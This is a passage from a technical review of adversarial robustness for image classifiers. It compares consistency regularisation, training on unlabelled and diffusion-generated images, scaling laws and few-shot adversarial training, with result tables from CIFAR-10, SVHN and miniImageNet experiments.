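Much of the gain also comes from the augmentations. The baselines in the table used only random crops and flips, while Cons-AT used AutoAugment, a more varied set of image changes that includes cutout. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, AutoAugment alone raised the final robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.9% to 55.2% under 100-step PGD. Adding the consistency term raised it another 1.2 points, to 56.4%.

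### Agreement with an averaged network

Mean Teacher is a method from semi-supervised learning that compares a network with an average of its own past versions. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues combine it with adversarial training. The network in training is the student, with weights $\theta$. The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the student's:

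$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta = 0.999$, the influence of any one version of the student halves after about 690 updates, or less than two passes through CIFAR-10. The student's loss is

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|p_\theta(x') - p_{\bar\theta}(x)\big\|^2$$

The student must classify the attacked image correctly and also match the teacher's prediction for the clean one. After training, developers keep the teacher. The teacher's predictions change more slowly than the student's. Unlike LBGAT, this method needs no separately trained guide.

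Early in training the predictions are too inaccurate to be useful targets, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues add the term only after pass 100, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting begins. They then increase its weight gradually. Adding the term from the first pass reduced clean accuracy from 83.56% to 79.46% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.75% to 49.63%.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the highest of any checkpoint. The last column is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, measured under ten-step PGD at the end of training.

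| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap between training and test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 |
| PGD training with Cons-AT | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 |
| PGD training with Mean Teacher | 83.56% | 50.75% | 17.41 |
| TRADES | 82.69% | 49.57% | 26.17 |
| TRADES with Cons-AT | 82.94% | 49.34% | 12.25 |
| TRADES with Mean Teacher | 82.36% | 51.16% | 15.50 |

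Unlike Cons-AT, Mean Teacher improved TRADES at its best checkpoint by 1.6 points. On a WideResNet-28-10, it improved PGD training by 1.9 points and TRADES by 2.9. Its benefit therefore isn't limited to avoiding the decline late in training.

A method can close the gap between training and test accuracy just by fitting the training images less well, so a small gap does not by itself mean that a network is robust. TRADES with Cons-AT had the smallest gap in the table but was slightly less robust than TRADES alone.

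The reduction in overfitting seems to come from the consistency term. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the student's own clean prediction as the target, the gap was almost the same as with the averaged teacher. Averaging raised robust accuracy soon after the learning rate dropped, but the student without it reached nearly the same accuracy by the end. They suggest that the squared difference works better than the KL divergence because it better prevents overconfident predictions.

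It is less clear how much the consistency term raises the best robust accuracy, because their main comparison does not include a network trained with weight averaging but without the consistency term. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ReBAT, a PreActResNet-18 trained this way reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below PGD training with Mean Teacher. The two experiments used different training settings, so this gap is not a reliable estimate of the term's effect.

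Methods without a consistency term can also stop the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, which reformulates adversarial training as a two-level optimisation problem. On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT showed no robust overfitting. It did much better than PGD training, TRADES and MART at the end of training, but only about as well as they did at the best checkpoint.

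### Consistency terms with fewer labels

Results at the end of training matter more when labels are scarce, because early stopping requires held-out labelled images. Holding out 1,000 images uses 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set but 20% of a set of 5,000. With only 100 held-out images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about five points, which is too large to identify the best checkpoint reliably. A method whose robust accuracy stays near its peak until training ends doesn't need early stopping.

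Tack and colleagues trained Cons-AT on 10%, 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10 and compared it with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also reduces robust overfitting. Cons-AT's advantage was much larger with 10% of the images than with the full dataset. With 10%, or about 500 images per class, Cons-AT reached 41.2% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD and AWP reached 34.7%. With the full dataset, they reached 56.4% and 55.4%.

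This is the best evidence that a consistency method can work with fewer labels, but it does not isolate the effect of the consistency term, because the experiment with smaller sets did not include a network trained with AutoAugment but without that term. Tack and colleagues attribute the advantage to the method's efficient use of augmentations, and AutoAugment alone accounted for most of the gain on the full dataset. The experiment with smaller sets also has no AutoAttack results.

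Other experiments with smaller training sets leave out consistency methods. Schmidt and colleagues varied the number of images only for PGD training. Raghunathan and colleagues also used only PGD training when they compared training-set sizes, and tested TRADES only on the full set. None of these experiments compares PGD training with TRADES or ALP at several sizes, so they cannot show whether a consistency term increases or reduces the number of labels a network needs. A good test would train each method on the same subsets, choose the weight of the consistency term for each size, and measure robustness with AutoAttack.

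An experiment to measure how many labels robust agreement needs would have to vary the number of labels while keeping all the images. When researchers shrink a labelled training set, they remove each image along with its label, although the consistency term could still use the image. If a consistency method does badly when trained on only 5,000 of 50,000 labelled images, the cause could be the missing labels or the missing images.

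## Using unlabelled and generated images in place of labelled ones

A consistency term needs no labels, so training on unlabelled images may provide much of the robustness that a small labelled set cannot. There is much room for improvement on CIFAR-10, where the boundary error of Mądry and colleagues' network is about three times its natural error.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) developed it independently in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Both groups proved it for the Gaussian model in which Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness can require many more labelled examples than accuracy does.

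### One labelled example in the Gaussian model

Each input in this model is $x = y\mu + \sigma z$, the average of its class plus random noise. Uesato and colleagues' learner has one labelled example and $m$ unlabelled ones:

1. Use the labelled example to build a linear classifier with weights $y_1 x_1$. It is accurate but not robust.
2. Give each unlabelled input $x_i$ the label $\hat y_i$ that this classifier predicts, called a pseudo-label.
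3. Use the average $\hat w = \frac1m\sum_i \hat y_i x_i$ as the weights of the final classifier.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, if $\sigma \le \frac{1}{32}d^{1/4}$, the final classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability whenever

$$m \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant $c$. Schmidt and colleagues' method needs the same order of examples, but all of them labelled.

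The numerical example from the previous section has too much noise for the theorem to apply, but the procedure still works. The classifier built from one labelled example is so accurate that it will almost always label five unlabelled inputs correctly, and averaging them is then as good as averaging five labelled ones.

The pseudo-labels don't have to be this accurate. Carmon and colleagues split the final weights into signal and noise:

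$$\hat w = \Big(\frac1m\sum_i \hat y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_i \hat y_i z_i$$

The bracket is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If a quarter are wrong, the signal is $0.5\mu$, which is shorter than $\mu$ but points in the same direction. Averaging over roughly four times as many inputs makes up for the weaker signal. (The noise does not cancel completely, because each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own input, but the remainder is small in high dimensions.)

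Irrelevant inputs are a bigger problem. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many in total, or four times as many when half are irrelevant.

The theorem depends on the first classifier being accurate. A single label achieves that in the Gaussian model, but photographs require more.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

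Uesato and colleagues' method for neural networks, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), combines PGD adversarial training on the labelled images with a loss on the unlabelled ones. It has three versions:

- UAT-OT uses VAT's consistency term but replaces VAT's quick approximation of the attack with ten PGD steps.
- UAT-FT first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the others. The robust network then trains on attacked copies of those images as if the pseudo-labels were real.
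- UAT++ adds the two losses together, with a weight of 5 on the consistency term.

UAT-OT holds the clean prediction constant, as VAT does. Without this, the network learned to assign equal probability to every class on unlabelled images, which made its clean and adversarial predictions agree perfectly. Its training accuracy was high, but its test accuracy was close to chance even without an attack. TRADES holds neither prediction constant, but it avoids this problem on labelled images because the classification loss penalises uninformative predictions.

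The main experiment kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 400 per class, and removed them from 32,000 others. A similar experiment on SVHN used 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images. The table shows robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack. The two middle rows, which use only a consistency term, are calculated from the differences that Uesato and colleagues report.

| Use of the unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | SVHN, budget 0.01 |
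|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Consistency term, one-step attack (VAT) | 39.0% | 81.3% |
| Consistency term, ten-step attack (UAT-OT) | 45.4% | 82.9% |
| Consistency term and pseudo-labels (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| PGD training with all the labels restored | 55.5% | 86.2% |

UAT++ achieved 94% of the robustness gain from fully labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. The network trained on 1,000 labelled images (100 per class) and many unlabelled ones was 15 percentage points more robust than a network trained on 400 labelled images per class alone.

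The absolute figures are probably too high, because the attack was weak. Uesato and colleagues' best network, from a later experiment, had 63.7% accuracy under the same attack but only 56.3% under MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards every wrong class in turn. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled images is more reliable, since both networks were tested against the same attack.

To see how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of labels used to train the labelling classifier from 20,000 to 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Final robustness hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. In ordinary training on pseudo-labels, each additional point of label error reduced clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. They infer that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network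 to be stable. An image of a dog labelled "cat" is a poor example of a cat, but it still teaches the network not to change its answer when an attacker changes the pixels slightly.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images. In their method, robust self-training, an ordinary classifier with 96.0% test accuracy first assigns pseudo-labels to the new images. A second network then trains with the TRADES loss on batches containing equal numbers of original and new images.

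The resulting network reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts. A TRADES network of the same size, trained without the new images and stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 84.5% and 54.1%. The new images also eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy that Carmon and colleagues saw when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But the images did not provide robustness by themselves, since an ordinary network trained on the same images and pseudo-labels had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

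The effect of labels can be measured more cleanly on SVHN, because the same 531,000 extra images were available with and without labels. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% when using them with pseudo-labels and 86.4% when using them with true labels. The pseudo-labels were 98.4% correct, because the extra images are easier to classify than the test set.

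Carmon and colleagues also tested whether the consistency term alone could make use of the new CIFAR-10 images. They applied it to all 550,000 images but dropped the pseudo-labels, so the classification loss applied only to the original 50,000. Robust accuracy was 56.5% and clean accuracy 83.2%, compared with 62.5% and 89.7% with pseudo-labels. A likely reason is that a robust network predicts clean images less accurately than an ordinary classifier, so its predictions make poorer targets. Holding the clean prediction constant did not help in a test on a smaller network, and Carmon and colleagues saw no collapse without it, unlike Uesato and colleagues.

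In both papers, pseudo-labels therefore added a great deal to a consistency term. Most of the benefit in Carmon and colleagues' experiment came from labels that another model had supplied, even though a consistency term requires none.

Their second version of the method replaces the attack with Gaussian noise, as in Zheng and colleagues' stability training. At test time, the classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. This procedure, called randomised smoothing, makes it possible to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the vote, apart from a small chance of sampling error. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, only a quarter of the usual one, the new images raised provable accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Gradient masking can't explain this gain, because the guarantee covers every attack within that budget.

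### Images from the web

Both groups took their new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures found by searching the web for about 75,000 different words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked subset of this collection, and most of the other images show none of its ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10", and kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each of the other ten, though many of the images labelled as frogs or deer showed something else.

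The relevance of the unlabelled images mattered, though less than the Gaussian model might suggest. Adding 500,000 random images barely improved adversarial training. The improvement was noticeable when half the images were relevant, and with 80% relevant it was about as large as with the full selection. The first 100,000 images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000.

Uesato and colleagues found that adding too many web images could reduce accuracy under attack. They trained on CIFAR-10 with all its labels plus different amounts of filtered web images, using the same architecture as TRADES. TRADES had 52.6% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. Adding 100,000 images left this unchanged, 200,000 raised it to 53.4%, and 500,000 lowered it to 49.0%, probably because the largest set contained many more irrelevant pictures. A much deeper network reached 56.3% with 200,000 images, but they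 did not train it without the extra images, so the separate effects of depth and data are unclear.

Later evidence for extra images is stronger. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best model at the time had 65.87% robust accuracy with external images and 57.14% without them, against AutoAttack and MultiTargeted combined. By then, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive pictures.

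### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues replaced the web images with synthetic ones. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, sampled new images from it, and gave them pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. They then trained a robust network with TRADES on real and generated images together. A diffusion model worked best as the generator.

One million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.4% to 60.7%. With 100 million images and longer training, a larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, higher than any earlier model trained with external data.

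The benefit of generated images is surprising because the generator was trained only on images that the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues argue that the new images fill gaps between the existing ones, whereas ordinary augmentation produces images close to the originals. They tested this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other new images, using features from a separate network. For blends of two training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For images from the diffusion model, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often. Even very blurry samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when they made up 20% of each batch.

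*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model with almost the same procedure. The table shows AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-28-10 after 400 passes of 50,000 images each, regardless of how many images are available.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
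| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images, and larger sets added little, partly because training was too short to use them. A run of 400 passes uses 20 million images in total, including real ones, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. In a separate test with 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

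The quality of the generated images also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the diffusion model's sampling steps from 20 to five, the images scored noticeably worse on the standard measure of realism, and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

With this much data, the weight of the TRADES consistency term made less difference. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. Higher values did not improve robustness further.

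The feature alignment in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* consistently adds to the gain from generated images.

### How far more images can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the training set. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, again with TRADES, and fitted the formula

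$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Less realistic images change $B$ and increase $E$, so even an unlimited number of them can't reduce the loss as far as realistic images can.

According to the fit, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images, with the same amount of computation, and gained almost a percentage point. With more computation, they reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was still the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 in the 2026 VanillaBench comparison.

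| CIFAR-10 result | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All three results use the TRADES consistency loss. They show that the loss works well at scale, but not that it is necessary, because the comparisons do not include PGD training on the same images.

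The best network used 6,000 generated images for every real one in CIFAR-10, and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it suggests that adding images to current methods will not solve the problem.

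Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90%.

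These images are also relevant to the dispute over whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. In 32-by-32 images, a change of 8/255 sometimes seems to alter what human viewers see in the picture, although a classifier might still detect traces of the original class that people miss.

### Larger datasets and selective attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The success rate of adversarial attacks was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than models trained on far more data.

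These figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results. Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as geometric masks, blur and artistic renderings, chosen without access to the models' gradients. Most of the models had no adversarial training. The results are evidence that image quality matters, but they do not measure how much data a model needs to be robust to small worst-case perturbations.

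Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, tried to save computation by attacking only a quarter of the images in each batch, mostly those near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 40.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.0% when every image was attacked and 30.2% when the quarter was chosen at random. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256.

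The baseline of 38.0% is low for this architecture, since other PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks have exceeded 50% against ten-step attacks. The Robust Alignment experiments also suggest the opposite, because weakening the attack on images very close to the boundary hardly affected robustness. The method reduces the number of attacks, but training still requires every image and label.

### Where the need for data moves

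Unlabelled images can replace most of the labels in these experiments, but the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images still depend on human selection. People chose pictures that showed a single object from one of ten classes, and they rejected drawings. When Uesato and colleagues combined 4,000 labelled images with web images instead of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had filtered the web images, so even the lower figure relied on more than the 4,000 labels.

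Carmon and colleagues' test with fewer labels has the same limitation. With 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust self-training had higher robust accuracy than TRADES did with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was about two points lower than TRADES. But the classifier that selected the 500,000 web images had used every CIFAR-10 label. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to matter little, which is plausible given how well the method tolerated irrelevant images. Uesato and colleagues used 10,000 held-out images to choose the learning-rate schedule, so their experiment with 4,000 training labels also depended on those 10,000 validation labels.

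Using generated images shifts the need for labelled data to the generator and the model that labels its images. The labelling model can be fairly inaccurate. When Gowal and colleagues used one with 74.5% accuracy instead of 95.7%, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 fell only from 60.7% to 58.2%. Their diffusion model learned without labels. Wang and colleagues' main generator used labels because it produces images of a requested class, and it led to robust accuracy 0.9 points higher than a version without class labels.

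The generator's training data can matter much more. On Tiny ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.6% robust accuracy without generated images. Adding one million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised this to 23.4%. Adding the same number from a generator trained on the full ImageNet, which contains many more images of the same classes, raised it to 31.3%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on real images that the classifier was never trained on.

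A generator does not always need outside data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs only on the original CIFAR-100 training set, which has 500 images per class. With one million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 38.7% robust accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier network of that size trained without generated images. But the generator still had 50,000 images to learn from. With only a handful of images for each new class, a developer would need a generator, a labelling model or both trained on other classes.

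## Classes with only a few labelled examples

A few-shot classifier has to recognise new classes from one or five labelled images of each. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked three well-known few-shot methods that had no defence, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. With five labelled images per class, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 70% to 84% on clean images and was 0.00% on attacked images.

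Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, argued that existing defences could not solve this problem. The final version of their argument, in *Defensive Few-shot Learning*, has three premises:

- Existing defences need many labelled examples of each class.
- They assume that training and test images come from the same distribution, which is false when the test classes are new.
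- Some of their consistency terms are too tight. Forcing very close agreement on the training classes can make a model less robust on other classes.

### Support sets, query sets and episodes

In a 5-way 5-shot task, the classifier receives a support set of 25 labelled images, five from each of five classes. It then labels a query set of other images from the same classes. The attacker can change the query images but not the support images.

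Twenty-five images are too few to train a network, so most of the learning happens beforehand on an auxiliary set of other classes. The miniImageNet benchmark, for example, has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each. Of these classes, 64 form the auxiliary set, 16 are for tuning, and 20 are for testing.

Episodic training uses the auxiliary set to simulate few-shot tasks. Each simulated task, or episode, draws a few auxiliary classes, splits some of their images into a support set and a query set, and trains the network to label the query images. The final test uses new classes, but the network has already trained on the same kind of task. Li and colleagues therefore assume that training and test tasks share a distribution, rather than training and test images.

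Their first repair is to attack the query images in every episode. With $S$ for the support set, the loss on a query image $x$ and its adversarial copy $x'$ is

$$L(x, S, y) + L(x', S, y) + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

The first two terms are cross-entropies, and $D$ is the consistency term. The attack maximises the cross-entropy whichever $D$ they use.

### Agreement between local descriptors

The second repair changes what the consistency term compares. ATDA matches the covariance of the logits across a batch, and a few-shot task has too few images to estimate that covariance reliably. Li and colleagues instead compute statistics within each image. Before a convolutional network pools its features into one vector, it has a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, which they call local descriptors. A 21-by-21 grid with 64 features per region provides 441 descriptors, or 28,224 numbers,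 to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,080 free entries. (Neighbouring regions have similar content, so the descriptors are worth fewer than 441 independent samples.)

One version, KLD, treats the descriptors of each image as samples from a normal distribution and measures the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial distributions:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma'^{-1}\Sigma) + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma'}{\det\Sigma} + (\mu'-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma'^{-1}(\mu'-\mu) - c\Big]$$

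Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean descriptors, $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ are those of the adversarial ones, and $c$ is the number of features in each descriptor.

Another version, the task-conditioned distribution measure (TCD), also uses the covariance $\Sigma_S$ of all the descriptors in the support set:

$$(\mu-\mu')^{\top}\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu-\mu') + \big\|\Sigma_S^{-1/2}(\Sigma-\Sigma')\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big\|_F^2$$

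This measures each change relative to the normal variation within the task. If an attack shifts the mean by 1 in a direction where the support descriptors have a variance of 4, the first term is 0.25. For the same shift in a direction with a variance of 0.25, the first term is 4.

Neither version requires each region to keep its own descriptor. If an attack swapped the descriptors of two regions, the mean and covariance would stay the same and the penalty would be zero. The swap would also be harmless with DN4, the few-shot method that Li and colleagues mainly use, because DN4 compares a query's descriptors with the most similar ones in each class's support images, wherever they occur.

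The third repair is a symmetric KL term (SKL) on the predicted probabilities, which averages the two directions of the divergence:

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

For the earlier example, in which an attack changes the probabilities from $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ to $(0.40, 0.50, 0.10)$, the average of the KL divergences in both directions is 0.221. Li and colleagues expect this average to be more stable than the one-sided KL divergence and less strict than adversarial logit pairing (ALP).

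### Results on miniImageNet

The main tests use FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.01$ (about 2.6/255), less than a third of the usual perturbation budget. The network has only four convolutional layers. The table gives the 5-way 5-shot results for DN4.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (FGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| No episodes, no attack | 57.74% | 21.54% |
| No episodes, adversarial training | 52.12% | 38.19% |
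| Episodes, no attack | 70.39% | 8.65% |
| Episodes, adversarial training | 71.54% | 54.97% |
| Episodes, adversarial training and KL | 71.61% | 59.55% |
| Episodes, adversarial training and ALP | 72.14% | 60.87% |
| Episodes, adversarial training and KLD | 72.24% | 59.24% |
| Episodes, adversarial training and TCD | 72.33% | 60.65% |
| Episodes, adversarial training and SKL | 71.68% | 62.68% |

Episodic adversarial training was 16.8 percentage points more robust than the non-episodic version. Every consistency term added another four to eight points without reducing clean accuracy. The descriptor-based terms did no better here than ALP, which compares only predictions.

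### Where the labelled examples went

These methods still need many labelled examples, but the examples can come from other classes. The miniImageNet auxiliary set has 38,400 labelled images, with 600 per class, which is more per class than the CIFAR-100 training set used in ordinary robustness experiments. Li and colleagues trained on 200,000 episodes with 75 query images each, so each auxiliary image served as a query about 390 times on average.

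They also tested on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with only about 59 images for each of its 200 species, 130 of which form the auxiliary set. On five-shot tasks, the ordinary KL term raised robust accuracy from 66.15% to 73.66%, a larger gain than on miniImageNet. This suggests that an existing consistency term can help with far fewer than 500 images per class, at least when the classes are similar to one another and the attack is weak.

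### Whether ALP is too tight

In the main result, ALP beat KL by 1.3 points, which does not fit the claim that ALP is too tight for new classes. The result on one-shot CIFAR-100 tasks fits the claim better, since ALP raised robust accuracy only from 21.26% to 21.68%, while KL raised it to 30.18%. The next table gives robust accuracy under the same FGSM attack for all six datasets. AT is episodic adversarial training without a consistency term, and the other columns add one.

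| Dataset | 5-shot AT | KL | ALP | SKL | 1-shot AT | KL | ALP | SKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 54.97% | 59.55% | 60.87% | 62.68% | 41.01% | 42.32% | 39.30% | 42.46% |
| tieredImageNet | 53.73% | 59.26% | 60.55% | 61.64% | 40.51% | 40.30% | 39.28% | 41.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.67% | 42.37% | 40.59% | 44.79% | 21.26% | 30.18% | 21.68% | 31.98% |
| Stanford Dogs | 49.86% | 51.81% | 35.63% | 55.73% | 38.54% | 38.45% | 36.73% | 41.16% |
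| Stanford Cars | 56.08% | 59.12% | 61.54% | 65.22% | 34.56% | 35.97% | 33.77% | 38.50% |
| CUB | 66.15% | 73.66% | 57.61% | 76.99% | 36.28% | 35.14% | 42.25% | 43.09% |

ALP was the least reliable of the three terms. It lowered robust accuracy in seven of the twelve settings, by up to 14 points, and beat KL in only four. SKL raised robust accuracy in all twelve settings.

Tightness does not explain this pattern well, though. On CUB, ALP lowered five-shot accuracy by 8.5 points and raised one-shot accuracy by 6.0, although both cases used the same training species and the same test species. A direct test of whether a tight penalty transfers worse than a slack one would use test images very different from the training images. Li and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on dogs, cars and birds, and SKL beat adversarial training alone by 6 to 13 points. But they did not include ALP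 or the ordinary KL term, so their results can't be used to compare tight and slack penalties.

It is also unclear that ALP is the tighter penalty. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* describes ALP as comparing logits, which would indeed be stricter than comparing probabilities. However, the definitions that accompany its formula describe the compared outputs as class probabilities. For two probability distributions,

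$$\|p-q\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\|p-q\|_1^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where the second step is a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. On probabilities, the squared distance is therefore never larger than the KL divergence in either direction, or than SKL. In the worked example it is 0.18, against 0.221 for SKL. It also cannot exceed 2, while the KL divergence can grow without limit. Each term has its own weight $\lambda$, so these sizes do not settle which one constrains training more, but they give no support to calling the squared distance tight and the KL divergence slack.

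Chance may account for some of the differences. When Li and colleagues trained AT, ALP and KL six times each on miniImageNet with different random seeds, the results varied so much that they could not call any method strictly better. They therefore used the same seed for every method. This makes the results reproducible, but each figure in the table still comes from a single run, and another seed could change the ranking.

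The one-shot CIFAR-100 results look particularly fragile. Of the seven methods tested, four had robust accuracies between 21.2% and 21.8%, and the other three between 30.1% and 32.0%. The low group included TCD, one of the proposed repairs. This gap could mean that training typically ended in one of two outcomes, and that small differences decided which.

The group's two papers also report opposite effects for ALP. In the 2019 version, it raised robust accuracy on five-shot CIFAR-100 tasks from 20.81% to 24.19%, but in the final version it lowered accuracy from 41.67% to 40.59%. For the final version, the group trained with perturbations up to twice as large and changed several other settings. In 2019, Li and colleagues had used the squared distance between predictions in their own method, but they later decided that it was too strict.

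### Attacks with more steps

FGSM is a weak test, especially for networks trained on FGSM examples. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* therefore also reports results for networks trained on ten-step PGD examples with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. The table shows how they performed on five-shot miniImageNet tasks. DeepFool looks for a small change that alters the decision, and neither it nor C&W maximises the cross-entropy.

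| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | DeepFool | C&W | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT on FGSM examples | 71.86% | 28.60% | 37.25% | 19.57% | 58.51% |
| AT on PGD examples | 66.96% | 50.31% | 48.99% | 29.63% | 59.86% |
| AT on PGD examples, with KLD | 68.68% | 58.03% | 50.67% | 31.90% | 64.58% |
| AT on PGD examples, with TCD | 68.43% | 58.83% | 50.55% | 32.39% | 64.47% |
| AT on PGD examples, with SKL | 68.98% | 58.04% | 42.21% | 22.77% | 64.48% |

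The network trained on FGSM examples lost half its robust accuracy when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD. The high figures in the earlier tables are therefore weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

SKL, the best method under FGSM, raised accuracy under PGD by 7.7 points but lowered it by about 7 points under both DeepFool and C&W. This suggests that much of its gain under PGD came from making that attack less effective, as with MART. The drops under DeepFool and C&W also contradict the paper's claim that all three proposed terms improve accuracy under every kind of attack. KLD and TCD did improve accuracy under every attack, but only by 1.6 to 2.8 points under DeepFool and C&W. On one-shot tasks, SKL was slightly more accurate than AT under every attack.

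These tests leave out ALP and the ordinary KL term, but in the 2019 version Li and colleagues trained and tested ALP with PGD at a budget of 0.01. ALP raised robust accuracy from 27.51% to 32.24% on miniImageNet and from 20.11% to 22.61% on CIFAR-100. The method they proposed at the time scored within 0.2 points of ALP on both datasets.

### Episodes or one large classifier

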